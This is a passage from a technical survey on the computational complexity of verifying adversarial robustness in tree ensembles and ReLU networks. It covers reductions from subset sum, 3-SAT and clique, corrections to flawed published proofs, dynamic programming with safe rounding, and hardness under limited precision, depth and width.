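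Verification of stump ensembles is therefore NP-hard for every finite $p > 0$. Wang and colleagues claim NP-completeness for the same range, which also requires membership in NP. Membership is clear when $p$ is a whole number, because we can add the $p$-th powers of the distances exactly and compare the sum with $k^p$. But for $p = 1/2$, checking a list of leaves means comparing sums of square roots, and no general polynomial-time method for this is known.

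The formula for the thresholds also shows how the hardness disappears as $p$ grows. For $p = 100$, the threshold is about 1.007 for an item of weight 2 and about 1.072 for an item of weight 1,000. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 1.1 can cross both, so the weights no longer matter.

### A false attack from 9 + 16 = 25

The hardness theorem of Calzavara and colleagues covers large-spread ensembles, a class that *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduced. An ensemble is large-spread for a budget $k$ if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than $2k$ apart. A feature that moves by at most $k$ can then cross thresholds in only one tree. If no two trees share a feature, as with the stumps built from subset sum, the ensemble is large-spread for every budget.

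For $p > 1$, the extension of the L1 reduction replaces $s_i$ with $s_i^p$ as both the threshold and the score of stump $i$, and replaces $G$ with $G^p$ as both the budget and the decision threshold. We can test this with the integers 3 and 4 and $p = 2$. The first stump's threshold and score are both 9, the second's are both 16, and each feature starts at 1/3.

| Target | Does a subset reach it? | Score needed | Score if both stumps flip | Is there an attack? |
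|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 25 | 25 | yes |
| 7 | yes, 3 + 4 | 49 | 25 | no |

For the target 5, crossing both thresholds takes an L2 distance just over

$$\sqrt{(9 - \tfrac{1}{3})^2 + (16 - \tfrac{1}{3})^2} \approx 17.9,$$

well within the budget of 25. The ensemble therefore has an attack, although the only possible sums are 3, 4 and 7. For the target 7, both stumps together score too little, so no budget is large enough. The construction fails in both directions.

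The reduction also fails under a more charitable reading, in which the thresholds stay at 3 and 4 and $G^p$ limits the $p$-th power of the distance. Crossing both thresholds then takes a squared distance just over 20.6, which is still within 25, and the scores are the same as before. Under either reading, the model compares a sum of squares with $G^2$, while subset sum concerns the sum of the integers themselves. If a solution contains at least two integers, the sum of their squares is less than the square of their sum, so the solution does not produce an attack.

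The construction should have taken roots of the thresholds instead of powers. The repaired knapsack reduction does this correctly if each item's weight and value are both $s_i$, and the weight limit and value target are both $G$. Crossing both thresholds then takes a squared distance of 3 + 4 = 7, which exceeds the squared budget of 5.5 for the target 5 but is within the squared budget of 7.5 for the target 7. Each feature still occurs in only one stump, so the ensembles are large-spread. The theorem of Calzavara and colleagues therefore holds for every whole number $p \geq 1$, although their proof covers only $p = 1$. Their February 2024 preprint contains the faulty extension, and the 2025 version repeats it.

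### A reduction that writes too much

For L0, the stumps no longer work because crossing any threshold counts as one changed feature, however far away the threshold is. Calzavara and colleagues replace each stump with a deep tree that requires more changes for larger integers. For the integer $s_i$, they create $s_i$ new features and a chain of $s_i$ tests, one for each feature. An input scores $s_i$ if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The attacker must therefore change $s_i$ features to gain $s_i$ points. The budget and the decision threshold are both $G$.

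This construction always gives the right answer. Attacks need no offset, because the cost is a whole number and does not depend on how far a feature moves beyond its threshold. For the integers 3, 5 and 7, the ensemble has 15 features and 15 tests. With a budget of 8, the attacker can change all the features of the first two trees and score 8. With a budget of 9, the best score is still 8, so the ensemble is robust when the target is 9.

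The reduction's output can be exponentially larger than its input. Thirty integers of 100 bits each take 3,000 bits to write, but their chains contain more than $10^{31}$ tests. Calzavara and colleagues argue that the reduction runs in polynomial time because it does not need to write out every leaf. But it still has to write the tests, each on a different feature, and an input with a value for each feature. The reduction is fast only if the integers are small, and in that case the textbook dynamic programming algorithm for knapsack already solves subset sum quickly.

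The verification algorithm in the same paper implies that no other reduction can prove the theorem unless P equals NP. Under L0, a large-spread ensemble cannot have two trees that share a feature, so the trees can be attacked independently. The algorithm adapts the knapsack table, with trees in place of items and the budget in place of the capacity. For each entry, it tries every leaf of the tree, counts how many features must change to reach it, and records the best total gain. The running time is proportional to the budget $k$, and Calzavara and colleagues call it pseudo-polynomial because the definition does not bound $k$.

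But an input with $d$ features has only $d$ features to change, so we can replace any budget $k$ above $d$ with $d$. We can also ignore features that no tree tests, which leaves at most $N$ features, where $N$ is the number of nodes in the ensemble. The table then takes on the order of $N^2$ steps. Their bound also contains the factor $2^D$, where $D$ is the depth of the deepest tree, but this is only an upper bound on the number of leaves in a tree. For example, a chain of seven tests has 8 leaves, while $2^7$ is 128.

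Verification under L0 takes polynomial time for large-spread ensembles. The cap changes the problem's complexity classification but matters little in practice, since Calzavara and colleagues test L0 budgets of 1 to 3 on images with 784 features.

| Model | L-infinity | L0 | Lp for whole numbers $p \geq 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Stump ensemble | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
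| Large-spread ensemble, majority vote | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Large-spread ensemble, summed scores | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Arbitrary tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The row for majority votes comes from *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. Because all votes count the same, a verifier can start by flipping the votes of the trees that need the smallest change to the input, which takes on the order of $N + m \log m$ steps for $m$ trees. The 3-SAT encoding shows that the problem in the last row is hard even under L-infinity and L0.

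### A checklist

Reductions outside machine learning can also contain errors. *Verification of NP-hardness Reduction Functions for Exact Lattice Problems* (2023) describes a project to check hardness proofs by computer. The proofs concern two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points: finding the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice and finding the lattice point closest to a given target, both under the L-infinity norm. Formalising the published proofs uncovered a number of mistakes. The norm also affected which kind of reduction was known. At the time, researchers had an ordinary reduction for the shortest vector problem under L-infinity but only a randomised one for Euclidean distance.

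Few authors formalise their proofs, but a reader can find many errors with pencil and paper.

1. Write out one complete instance, including the label, the budget and the tie rule, and run the model on the unperturbed input. If the prediction is already wrong, the model is not robust, whatever the answer to the source problem.

2. Work through a yes-instance and a no-instance, and choose awkward ones. Good candidates are solutions that meet a limit exactly, targets just below the sum of all the integers, and coincidences such as 9 + 16 = 25. For stump ensembles with one stump per feature, a short program can try all $2^m$ sets of thresholds and compare the result with the source problem for every small instance.

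3. Look at every place where two quantities can be equal. Check whether the model's test is strict there and whether the proof needs the attacker to pass it. With integer data, shifting a limit by 1/2 often removes the difficulty.

4. Start the proof from an arbitrary attack, which may use fractions where the designer expected 0 or 1. The Boolean gadget in *Reluplex* failed this test.

5. Insert a 100-bit integer and count the features, nodes and digits that the reduction writes. Trying small examples does not replace this step, since the L0 chains give the right answer on all of them. Irrational numbers need rounding, with a bound on the total error.

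6. Look for a fast algorithm that covers the instances the reduction produces, and check whether its running time depends on a parameter that we can cap. If such an algorithm exists, either the algorithm or the reduction is wrong, unless P equals NP.

7. Compare the theorem with what the proof establishes. A proof for L1 does not settle L2, hardness of reachability does not imply hardness of robustness, and a reduction alone does not show membership in NP. If the theorem concerns a restricted class, every model that the reduction builds must belong to it.

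8. After finding an error, judge the theorem separately from its proof. Try to repair the reduction, and also try to solve the problem quickly. For $p = 2$, a repair exists. For L0, the second attempt succeeds, and no repair can save the theorem unless P equals NP.

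## How large the numbers must be: weak and strong hardness

A reduction from subset sum proves hardness only for instances with very large numbers. Subset sum can be solved in polynomial time when its integers are small, and the reductions copy these integers into the stumps or the node features. A 3-SAT formula contains no numbers, and encoding it in trees and ReLU networks requires only small ones, so the reductions from 3-SAT also prove hardness for models with small weights.

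*On Strong NP-Completeness of Rational Problems* (Wojtczak, 2018) defines a problem as strongly NP-complete if it remains NP-complete when all its numbers are at most polynomial in the size of the rest of the instance. Such a problem has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P equals NP, because the algorithm would solve these instances with small numbers in polynomial time.

### From clauses to digits

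Subset sum is itself hard because 3-SAT reduces to it. Grüne and Wulf (2024), in *On the Complexity of Recoverable Robust Optimization in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, describe the textbook reduction, which they credit to Sipser. It builds integers with one digit for each variable and one for each clause. For the single clause $\neg X_1 \vee \neg X_2 \vee X_3$, these are the integers:

| Meaning | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Clause | Integer |
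|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1000 |
| $X_1$ false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1001 |
| $X_2$ true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| $X_2$ false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| $X_3$ true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| $X_3$ false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Filler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Target** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1114 |

The target has a 1 in each variable's column, so a solution must choose exactly one of the two integers for each variable. In the clause column, the chosen integers contribute 1 per true literal, and the fillers can add at most 3. The column can therefore reach 4 if and only if at least one literal is true. The only assignment that violates the clause makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ true and $X_3$ false. Its integers sum to 1110, which the fillers can raise to at most 1113.

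No column sums to more than 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so nothing carries over into the next column, and each digit of the target is a separate condition. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes 500 integers with up to 250 digits each. The stump reduction then turns these into 500 stumps with thresholds of up to 250 digits, or about 830 bits. A 64-bit floating-point number keeps about 16 significant digits, too few even for the 50 variable columns.

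A better reduction could shorten these integers somewhat, but their values could not be polynomial in the size of the formula unless P equals NP. If they were, we could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time by running the reduction and then the dynamic programme for subset sum.

### The dynamic programme

Suppose each stump tests its own feature. Let $c_i$ be the distance that flips stump $i$, and let $g_i$ be the number of points the attacker gains by flipping it. Assume for now that the budget is in L1 and that all the distances are whole numbers. Let $M[i, q]$ be the largest gain from the first $i$ stumps at a total cost of at most $q$. Then $M[0, q] = 0$, and

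$$M[i, q] = \begin{cases} M[i-1, q] & \text{if } c_i > q, \\ \max\big(M[i-1, q],\; M[i-1, q - c_i] + g_i\big) & \text{if } c_i \leq q. \end{cases}$$

The two terms in the maximum correspond to leaving stump $i$ alone and flipping it. With $m$ stumps and a budget of $k$, an attack exists if $M[m, k]$ is at least the number of points the attacker needs.

For the integers 3, 5 and 7, we can place the input at the origin and use tests of the form $x_i \geq s_i$, where $s_i$ is the $i$th integer. Flipping a stump then requires increasing $x_i$ by $s_i$, and the gain is also $s_i$.

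| Stumps available | $q$ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The last entry is 10 because using 7 of the budget on the third stump leaves 3 for the others, and the total gain of 7 + 3 points is more than the 8 in the row above. With a target of 8, the attacker needs to gain 8 points within a budget of 8, and the table shows that this is possible. With a target of 9, the best gain is still 8, so the ensemble is robust.

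If several stumps test the same feature, the table has one row per feature, and the maximum runs over all intervals the feature can reach. For other whole numbers $p$, the costs are the $p$-th powers of the distances and the last column is $k^p$.

Only the distances have to be whole numbers, while the gains in score can be arbitrary. We could also swap their roles and record the smallest distance for each total gain. Both tables are therefore too large to compute efficiently only if the stump ensemble's distances and scores both need many digits.

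With 300 stumps whose flipping distances are integers up to 255, as with 8-bit pixel values, the total cost is at most 300 × 255 = 76,500, so the table has at most 301 × 76,501 entries, or about 23 million. Each row depends only on the previous one, so a program needs only two rows in memory. A budget below 76,500 removes the columns beyond it. Under L2, a squared distance can reach 65,025, and the full table grows to about 5.9 billion entries. For thresholds with 250 digits, the table could need about $10^{250}$ columns.

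### Rounding in the safe direction

Distances with decimals can be scaled up to whole numbers, but the scaling enlarges the table. If features have three decimal places, their squared distances have six, and the table needs a million columns for each unit of the squared budget. A verifier can use a coarser grid, as long as it never overestimates the distance an attack requires. Calzavara and colleagues round the $p$-th powers of the distances down and the budget up, so their verifier misses no attack but is incomplete.

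In the original stump reduction for 3, 5 and 7, with strict tests and an offset of 1/4, flipping the stumps takes changes of just over 2.75, 4.75 and 6.75, respectively.

- **Target 8.** Flipping the stumps for 3 and 5 is an attack, with a cost of just over 7.5. Rounded down to multiples of 2, the distances are 2 and 4, and the verifier finds the attack. Rounded up, they are 4 and 6, which exceed the budget of 8, so the verifier would wrongly certify the model.
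- **Target 9.** The ensemble is robust, because flipping the stumps for 3 and 7 costs just over 9.5. Rounded down to whole numbers, the distances are 2 and 6, which fit into the budget of 9, so the verifier raises a false alarm. On a grid of 1/4 the distances are exact, and the false alarm disappears.

Wang and colleagues build the same precaution into their recursion. They go through the features one by one and record the lowest total score that an attacker can achieve within a budget of $a$ grid steps of width $\nu$:

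$$\tilde{D}(a\nu, j+1) = \min_{1 \leq b \leq a} \Big[\tilde{D}\big((a - b + 1)\nu, j\big) + C(b\nu, j+1)\Big].$$

Here $C(b\nu, j+1)$ is the lowest score that feature $j+1$ can contribute if it moves by less than $b\nu$. A feature that moves by $2.3\nu$ needs $b = 3$, but the +1 term counts the move as only two steps. Without it, the move would count as three, and the verifier could miss an attack.

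The recursion as printed adds the distances themselves, which is correct for L1. For L2, moving two features by 3 and 4 takes a budget of 5, but the recursion would count it as 7 and could certify a model that this move fools. For general $p$, the grid therefore has to measure $p$-th powers of distances. Wang and colleagues give the running time as order $Pd + T$ for $P$ grid steps, $d$ features and $T$ stumps. This matches a direct implementation when each feature has only a few stumps. If a feature has many thresholds, a direct implementation tries each of them at each grid step, which takes on the order of $PT$ operations in total.

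With $m$ stumps on separate features and an L1 attacker, rounding reduces the distance needed for each flip by less than $\nu$ and increases the budget by less than $\nu$. So if the verifier raises an alarm, a real attack exists within a budget of $k + (m+1)\nu$. For 300 stumps and a tolerance of 1%, we can set $\nu = k/30{,}100$, which gives a table of about 9 million entries, however many digits the distances have. The verifier then errs only on models that are robust at $k$ but not at $1.01k$.

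Knapsack also has a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any $\epsilon > 0$, an algorithm finds a selection worth at least $1 - \epsilon$ times the optimum, in time polynomial in the instance size and $1/\epsilon$.

### Short fractions with a large common denominator

Scaling to whole numbers works well for decimals because they share a power of ten as a denominator, but arbitrary fractions may not have a convenient common denominator. The ten fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on up to 1/29 are each short to write, but their common denominator is about 6.5 billion, and it grows exponentially as we add primes.

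Wojtczak proves that subset sum and knapsack are strongly NP-complete when the inputs may be arbitrary fractions. His reduction from a variant of 3-SAT gives each variable and each clause its own prime number instead of its own digit. Fractions with different prime denominators and small numerators cannot cancel each other, so each prime imposes a separate condition, as each digit column did. Every numerator and denominator stays small.

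If we copy such fractions into stumps with tests of the form $x_i \geq w_i$, the stump reduction still works, because an attack must have L1 size at most the target and score at least the target. Exact L1 verification of stump ensembles with arbitrary fractions is therefore strongly NP-hard. This strong hardness does not arise for ensembles that store their numbers as finite decimals or binary fractions. Strong hardness usually rules out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, but the standard theorem assumes a whole-number objective, and Wojtczak shows that knapsack with fractions still has such a scheme.

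### Why low precision does not help ReLU networks

In both 3-SAT encodings, the one for trees and the networks of Sälzer and Lange, the numbers are small constants, except for the output threshold, which is at most about the number of clauses or variables. Verification is therefore strongly NP-hard for tree ensembles and ReLU networks, and it has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm unless P = NP.

Adding columns to the table for stumps is not enough to cover these models. The table works because later rows depend on earlier choices only through their total cost. In the tree encoding of 3-SAT, a later clause also depends on which variables the attacker has already made true, so with 50 variables a table might have to distinguish $2^{50}$ assignments.

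This leads to different conclusions for fixed-point models, which store every number as a multiple of $2^{-f}$ in $b$ bits. Two such numbers differ by at most $2^b - 1$ steps, or 255 for 8 bits. For any fixed bit width, the dynamic programme therefore verifies stump ensembles in polynomial time if the scores add up without rounding or overflow. For ReLU networks, Henzinger and colleagues note that the hardness argument from 3-SAT carries over to quantised arithmetic, and Alsmann and colleagues give the details. Their gadgets use only 0, 1/2 and 1, which any reasonable format represents exactly, but one unit adds up the outputs of all $n$ clauses and needs about $\log_2 n$ bits for the integer part, or 8 bits for 200 clauses.

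The format does not have to grow with the formula, however. Take 8-bit numbers with three fractional bits, which are the multiples of 1/8 from −16 to 15.875. The function

$$t(x) = \text{ReLU}(8x - 4) - \text{ReLU}(8x - 5)$$

is 0 for $x \leq 1/2$ and 1 for $x \geq 5/8$, and the format has no values in between. Every input therefore becomes exactly true or false. The OR gadget combines these values into clauses, and we can join the clauses in pairs with $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. For 200 clauses, eight rounds of pairing reduce them to a single output, and no intermediate value leaves the range of the format.

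We obtain a robustness instance by starting every feature at 1/2 and adding a clause that contains only a new variable, as in the tree encoding, so that the network initially outputs 0. With an L-infinity budget of 1/8, the attacker can make any variable true, so the output can reach 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Robustness verification is therefore NP-hard even for 8-bit ReLU networks, although the number of layers here grows with the logarithm of the number of clauses.

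### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point format covers a much wider range with the same number of bits. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2025) writes the nonzero 32-bit numbers as

$$(-1)^s \cdot 2^e \cdot \left(1 + \frac{k}{2^{23}}\right),$$

where $s$ is 0 or 1 and $k$ is a whole number below $2^{23}$. In the standard format, the exponent $e$ of such a number runs from −126 to 127. All these numbers are multiples of $2^{-149}$, but the largest is close to $2^{128}$. Scaling them to whole numbers can therefore produce values near $2^{277}$, or about $2 \times 10^{83}$, far too many for the columns of a table. Safe rounding deals with this wide range of distances by rounding the tiny ones down to zero.

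Another problem is that floating-point arithmetic rounds the total each time a score is added. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ gives $2^{24}$, so a stump worth one point adds nothing if the running total has reached $2^{24}$. The gain from flipping a stump then depends on the scores added before it, so the original recursion, which adds fixed gains, can give a wrong answer.

For ensembles with one stump per feature, we can fix this by processing the stumps in the order the model adds them and recording in a table the smallest perturbation that produces each possible rounded total. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 totals, so 300 stumps need about 20 million entries, however wide the exponent range. A 32-bit format could need about $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ entries.

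Alsmann and colleagues encounter a related difficulty when an instance gives exact weights, a bit width in binary and a bit-vector specification. For fixed-point numbers, they check the network's computation bit by bit and store only the carries, which takes polynomial memory. Adding two floating-point numbers requires first shifting one of them by the difference between the exponents, and a bit-by-bit check has to store the bits in between. If the exponent field has a fixed width, the shift is bounded and the problem remains in PSPACE. If the width may vary, the number of bits to store can be exponential in the size of the instance, so they prove only the weaker upper bound NEXP and leave the exact complexity open.

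## Restricting the network: depth, input dimension and width

Limiting the precision of a ReLU network does not make verification easy, so one might limit its shape instead. The reduction from 3-SAT works with one hidden layer, but for each Boolean variable the network needs one input and at least two hidden units. The reduction therefore leaves open whether verification is easy for a controller with five sensor readings, or for a deep network with only a few units per layer.

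### Two ways to depend on the number of inputs

Suppose a network has $d$ inputs and its description takes $N$ bits. An algorithm that needs $N^d$ steps is polynomial for every fixed $d$, but the degree of the polynomial grows with $d$. If an algorithm needs $2^d N^2$ steps instead, the degree stays at 2. For $N = 1000$ and $d = 10$, the first algorithm takes $10^{30}$ steps and the second about $10^9$. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ if some algorithm solves it in time $\rho(d) \cdot N^c$, where $\rho$ is any function and $c$ is a constant.

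W[1]-hardness is the standard evidence that no such algorithm exists, much as NP-hardness is evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm. A typical W[1]-hard problem is to find a clique of size $k$ in a graph, meaning $k$ nodes that are all joined to each other. Trying every set of $k$ nodes takes about $n^k$ steps for $n$ nodes, and nobody knows how to remove $k$ from the exponent. In a reduction that transfers this hardness to verification, the number of inputs may depend on $k$ but not on the size of the graph. The reduction from 3-SAT doesn't meet this condition because its number of inputs grows with the formula.

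The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, gives sharper lower bounds. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{o(n)}$, such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$. It implies that no algorithm finds a clique of size $k$ in a graph with $n$ vertices in time $\rho(k) \cdot n^{o(k)}$, so the exponent of $n$ has to grow at least in proportion to $k$.

### Counting linear regions

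In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of $n$ units, each unit switches between off and on along a line in the plane. These $n$ lines cut the plane into at most $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ regions, each with a single on/off pattern. For $n = 100$ there are at most 5,051 regions, although there are $2^{100}$ on/off patterns. Almost none of the patterns occur, so a verifier can skip the rest.

With $d$ inputs, the number of regions is at most of order $n^d$. The network is linear in each region, so a second hidden layer can cut each one into at most order $n^d$ pieces, and so on. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, turn this into an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and solves linear programs in each. They count the output as a layer, so a network with $\ell$ layers has $\ell - 1$ hidden ones,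 and the running time is

$$n^{(\ell-1)d} \cdot \text{poly}(N),$$

where $n$ is the width, the largest number of units in a hidden layer. The algorithm handles any input region and output property given by linear inequalities, which includes robustness under L-infinity.

For five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the first factor is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. This is far below the $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns of 300 units, but still too large to be practical. Froese and colleagues prove that, under ETH, no algorithm runs in time $\rho(d) \cdot N^{o(d)}$, even for one hidden layer. This rules out an exponent of $\sqrt{d}$ but not $d/2$.

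### Finding a clique with one hidden layer

The reduction starts from a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour.

Suppose there are three colours with two nodes each. We label the nodes 1 and 2 (red), 4 and 8 (green), and 13 and 21 (blue), and the edges are 1–8, 1–13, 8–13, 2–4 and 2–21. The nodes 1, 8 and 13 form a clique. For each node with label $w$, three ReLU units compute a spike:

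$$\text{ReLU}\big(8(x-w)+1\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(16(x-w)\big) + \text{ReLU}\big(8(x-w)-1\big).$$

The spike is 1 at $x = w$, falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8, and stays 0 beyond. For each edge, three more units compute a spike that is twice as wide and depends on the sum of two inputs. For example, the edge 1–8 has a spike where the red and green inputs add to 9.

The output is the sum of all the spikes. At the input (1, 8, 13), the three selected nodes contribute 3 and the three edges between them contribute 3, so the output is 6. Without the edge 8–13, it would be 5. In general, the largest output is $k + k(k-1)/2$ if a clique with all the colours exists. Otherwise, it is at least 1 lower.

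Each unit in the first hidden layer receives only one weighted sum of the inputs, so it cannot identify two nodes separately and then check whether an edge joins them. The sum of the two nodes' labels must therefore identify the edge. The labels 1 to 6 would fail, since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. The reduction instead uses a Sidon set, a set of integers whose pairwise sums are all different. The greedy Sidon set starts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21, and its $n$th member is at most of order $n^3$, so the labels are short.

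The reduction still works when inputs are fractional. If the output is less than 1 below the maximum, every colour must have a positive node spike, and every pair of colours must have a positive edge spike. Each input is then within 1/8 of some node's label, and the sum of any two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of their labels. Only an edge between the two nodes with those labels can produce a spike there, so that edge exists.

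Froese and colleagues state their results for two problems, deciding whether the output is ever positive and finding how large it can be in a box. To obtain a robustness instance, we can choose $M$ so that $[0, M]$ contains all the labels, take the centre of the box $[0, M]^k$ as the original input, and allow L-infinity perturbations of up to $M/2$. The classifier predicts +1 if the output is at least $k + k(k-1)/2 - 1/2$, and −1 otherwise. At the centre all the inputs are equal, and no two nodes share a label, so at most one colour has a positive node spike. The prediction there is therefore −1 for every graph when $k \geq 2$.

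This rules out an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the number of inputs $d$, through a factor such as $2^d$. Additional hidden layers make the problem harder, at least by the standard classification. With $\ell$ layers it is hard for W[$\ell - 1$], a class that contains W[1] and that most theorists believe grows with $\ell$. Part of this work appeared at ICLR 2026, but the theorems added in the extended version of September 2026 may not have been peer reviewed.

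Enumeration is still feasible for networks with two or three inputs and one hidden layer. Verification may also be easier when all weights after the first layer are non-negative, because the output is then a convex function of the input. Froese and colleagues compute the Lipschitz constant of such networks, which is the largest change in output per unit of perturbation. This takes polynomial time for L1 and $2^d$ times a polynomial for L-infinity. If an input's score is further from the decision threshold than this constant times the perturbation budget, the model is robust at that input.

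### One input with many digits

A network with one input and one hidden layer of $n$ units has at most $n + 1$ intervals to check. Each further layer can split every interval again, so a deep network can extract many separate choices from a single number.

Suppose the input is 472 and we want its decimal digits. For a threshold $a$, two ReLU units compute a step:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(2(x-a)+1\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(2(x-a)\big),$$

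which is 0 for $x \leq a - 1/2$ and 1 for $x \geq a$. The first hidden layer computes the steps at 100, 200, …, 900, and their sum is 4. The next layer subtracts 400 and does the same with 72 and the steps at 10, 20, …, 90, which gives 7 and leaves 2. If the digits stand for Boolean variables, the input 472 sets the variables numbered 4, 7 and 2 to true and the rest to false. Froese and colleagues use base $n$ for $n$ variables, so about $k$ layers let one number select $k$ of them. The remaining layers evaluate a formula.

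An input such as 399.75 produces a first "digit" of 3.5. Such a value cannot create a false attack, because if the formula has no solution with $k$ true variables, the layers that evaluate it never output a positive number, whatever real numbers they receive. Deciding whether a one-input ReLU network ever has a positive output is therefore NP-hard when the depth is unlimited.

The same construction can spread the $k$ digits over $d$ inputs, so that decoding each input takes only about $k/d$ layers. Adding inputs therefore reduces the number of layers needed, which explains why the exponent in the enumeration bound contains the product of input dimension and depth.

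Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, show a related result for models that add up separate neural networks, one for each feature. They study whether fixing some of the features guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take, which is a robustness question where the attacker fully controls the free features. The attacker can optimise each feature separately, and the problem is easy when each network has only one hidden layer. It is coNP-hard for deeper networks when the features are real numbers or integers with many bits. If each feature has only a constant number of possible values, the problem takes polynomial time, because a verifier can try every value of each feature separately.

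Verification can thus be hard even for a network with an additive structure, or for one with a single input. If the depth and the number of inputs are both fixed, verification by enumeration takes polynomial time. Low input precision also helps. A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer can test one by one if the network is small, but two such inputs have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations.

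### Networks with few units per layer

The digit extractor for $n$ variables needs about $2n$ units per layer. Verification is easy with one unit per layer, because each layer then applies an increasing or decreasing function to a single number. The whole network is therefore monotone, and with $L$ hidden layers it has at most $2L + 2$ linear pieces. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, an unreviewed preprint, investigates the width at which verification becomes hard. The problem it studies is deciding whether a network with one input can output zero.

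| Units per layer | Inputs whose $n$ base-4 digits are all 1 or 3 | All inputs in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The digits 1 and 3 stand for true and false. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump from one digit to the next. But because the leading digit is never 2, no encoded input lies between 1/2 and 3/4. Therefore, a function that equals 1 up to 1/2, rises from 1 to 3 between those points, and equals 3 from 3/4 onwards gives the correct leading digit.

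A narrow network can hold only a few numbers at a time, so this one stores the input $x$ and a flag and processes the clauses in turn. To start a clause, it replaces the flag with 3/4 plus a quarter of its old value. It then goes through the digits of $x$, moving each digit to the end of $x$ after using it. The first true literal subtracts 3/4 from the flag, and later true literals in the same clause have no effect.

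For example, 7/16 represents the assignment "true, false" for the formula $(X_1 \vee \neg X_2) \wedge (\neg X_1 \vee X_2)$, whose clauses have only two literals for brevity.

| Step | $x$ afterwards | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start clause 1 | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Use digit 1 ($X_1$ true) | 13/16 | 0 |
| Use digit 3 ($X_2$ false) | 7/16 | 0 |
| Start clause 2 | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Use digit 1 ($X_1$ true) | 13/16 | 3/4 |
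| Use digit 3 ($X_2$ false) | 7/16 | 3/4 |

The final flag is 0.30 in base 4. The digit 3 means that the second clause is false, and the digit 0 after it means that the first clause is true. For the assignment "true, true", encoded as 5/16, the final flag is 0.

If the attacker may use any number in [0, 1], some digits may be 0 or 2. For example, 5/8 is 0.22 in base 4, so its leading digit is 2, halfway between true and false. The network therefore needs a test for valid inputs. The ideal test is a function $F$ that removes the leading digit if it is 1 or 3 and returns 1 otherwise. Applying $F$ twice to 7/16 gives 3/4 and then 0. Applying it to 5/8 gives 1, and further applications still give 1 because $F(1) = 1$. After $n$ applications, the result is 0 exactly for the $2^n$ valid encodings, so repeating the same small gadget $n$ times can recognise exponentially many points.

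$F$ jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so a ReLU network has to replace each jump with a steep slope of small width $\varepsilon$. These slopes create false zeros. For $n = 2$, the point $1/4 - \varepsilon/4$ maps first to 1/4 and then to 0. Every false zero lies within $\varepsilon$ of an encoding with too few digits, here 1/4. Another gadget fills in missing digits with 1, turning 1/4 into 5/16. Because the gadgets are continuous, the network's output at the false zero is almost the same as at the valid input 5/16. The final output is the number of false clauses plus the result of the validity test, which occupies the fourth unit in each layer. This output can reach 0 if the formula is satisfiable, and is at least 1/2 everywhere if it is not.

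The proof has to bound how much the gadgets magnify a small error. It uses a factor of 16 for each digit processed, although one of its estimates gives 32. The bound still holds because the factor of 32 applies only to the effect of $x$ on the flag, while the error in $x$ grows by a factor of at most 4 per step. Over $m$ clauses and $n$ variables, the error in the flag therefore grows by a factor of less than $11 \cdot 4^{mn}$, which is below $16^{mn}$ whenever $mn \geq 2$.

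This network also yields a robustness instance. We take the input 1/2 with a perturbation budget of 1/2, and predict +1 if the output is at most 1/4 and −1 otherwise. At 1/2, the validity test returns 1 for every formula, so the initial prediction is always −1. Because the input has a single feature, all the Lp norms for $p \geq 1$ agree, so the hardness holds for each.

Limiting a network's width therefore does not by itself make verification fast, except at width 1 and possibly at widths 2 and 3. The preprint conjectures that verification is NP-hard even at width 2. But the hard networks have to be deep, because fixing both width and depth fixes the number of ReLU units, and networks with a fixed number of ReLU units are easy to verify. The hard networks also require extreme precision. For 50 variables and 200 clauses, the proof's choice of $\varepsilon$ leads to a weight of about 120,000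 bits, which no standard floating-point format can represent.

### Applying the same network repeatedly

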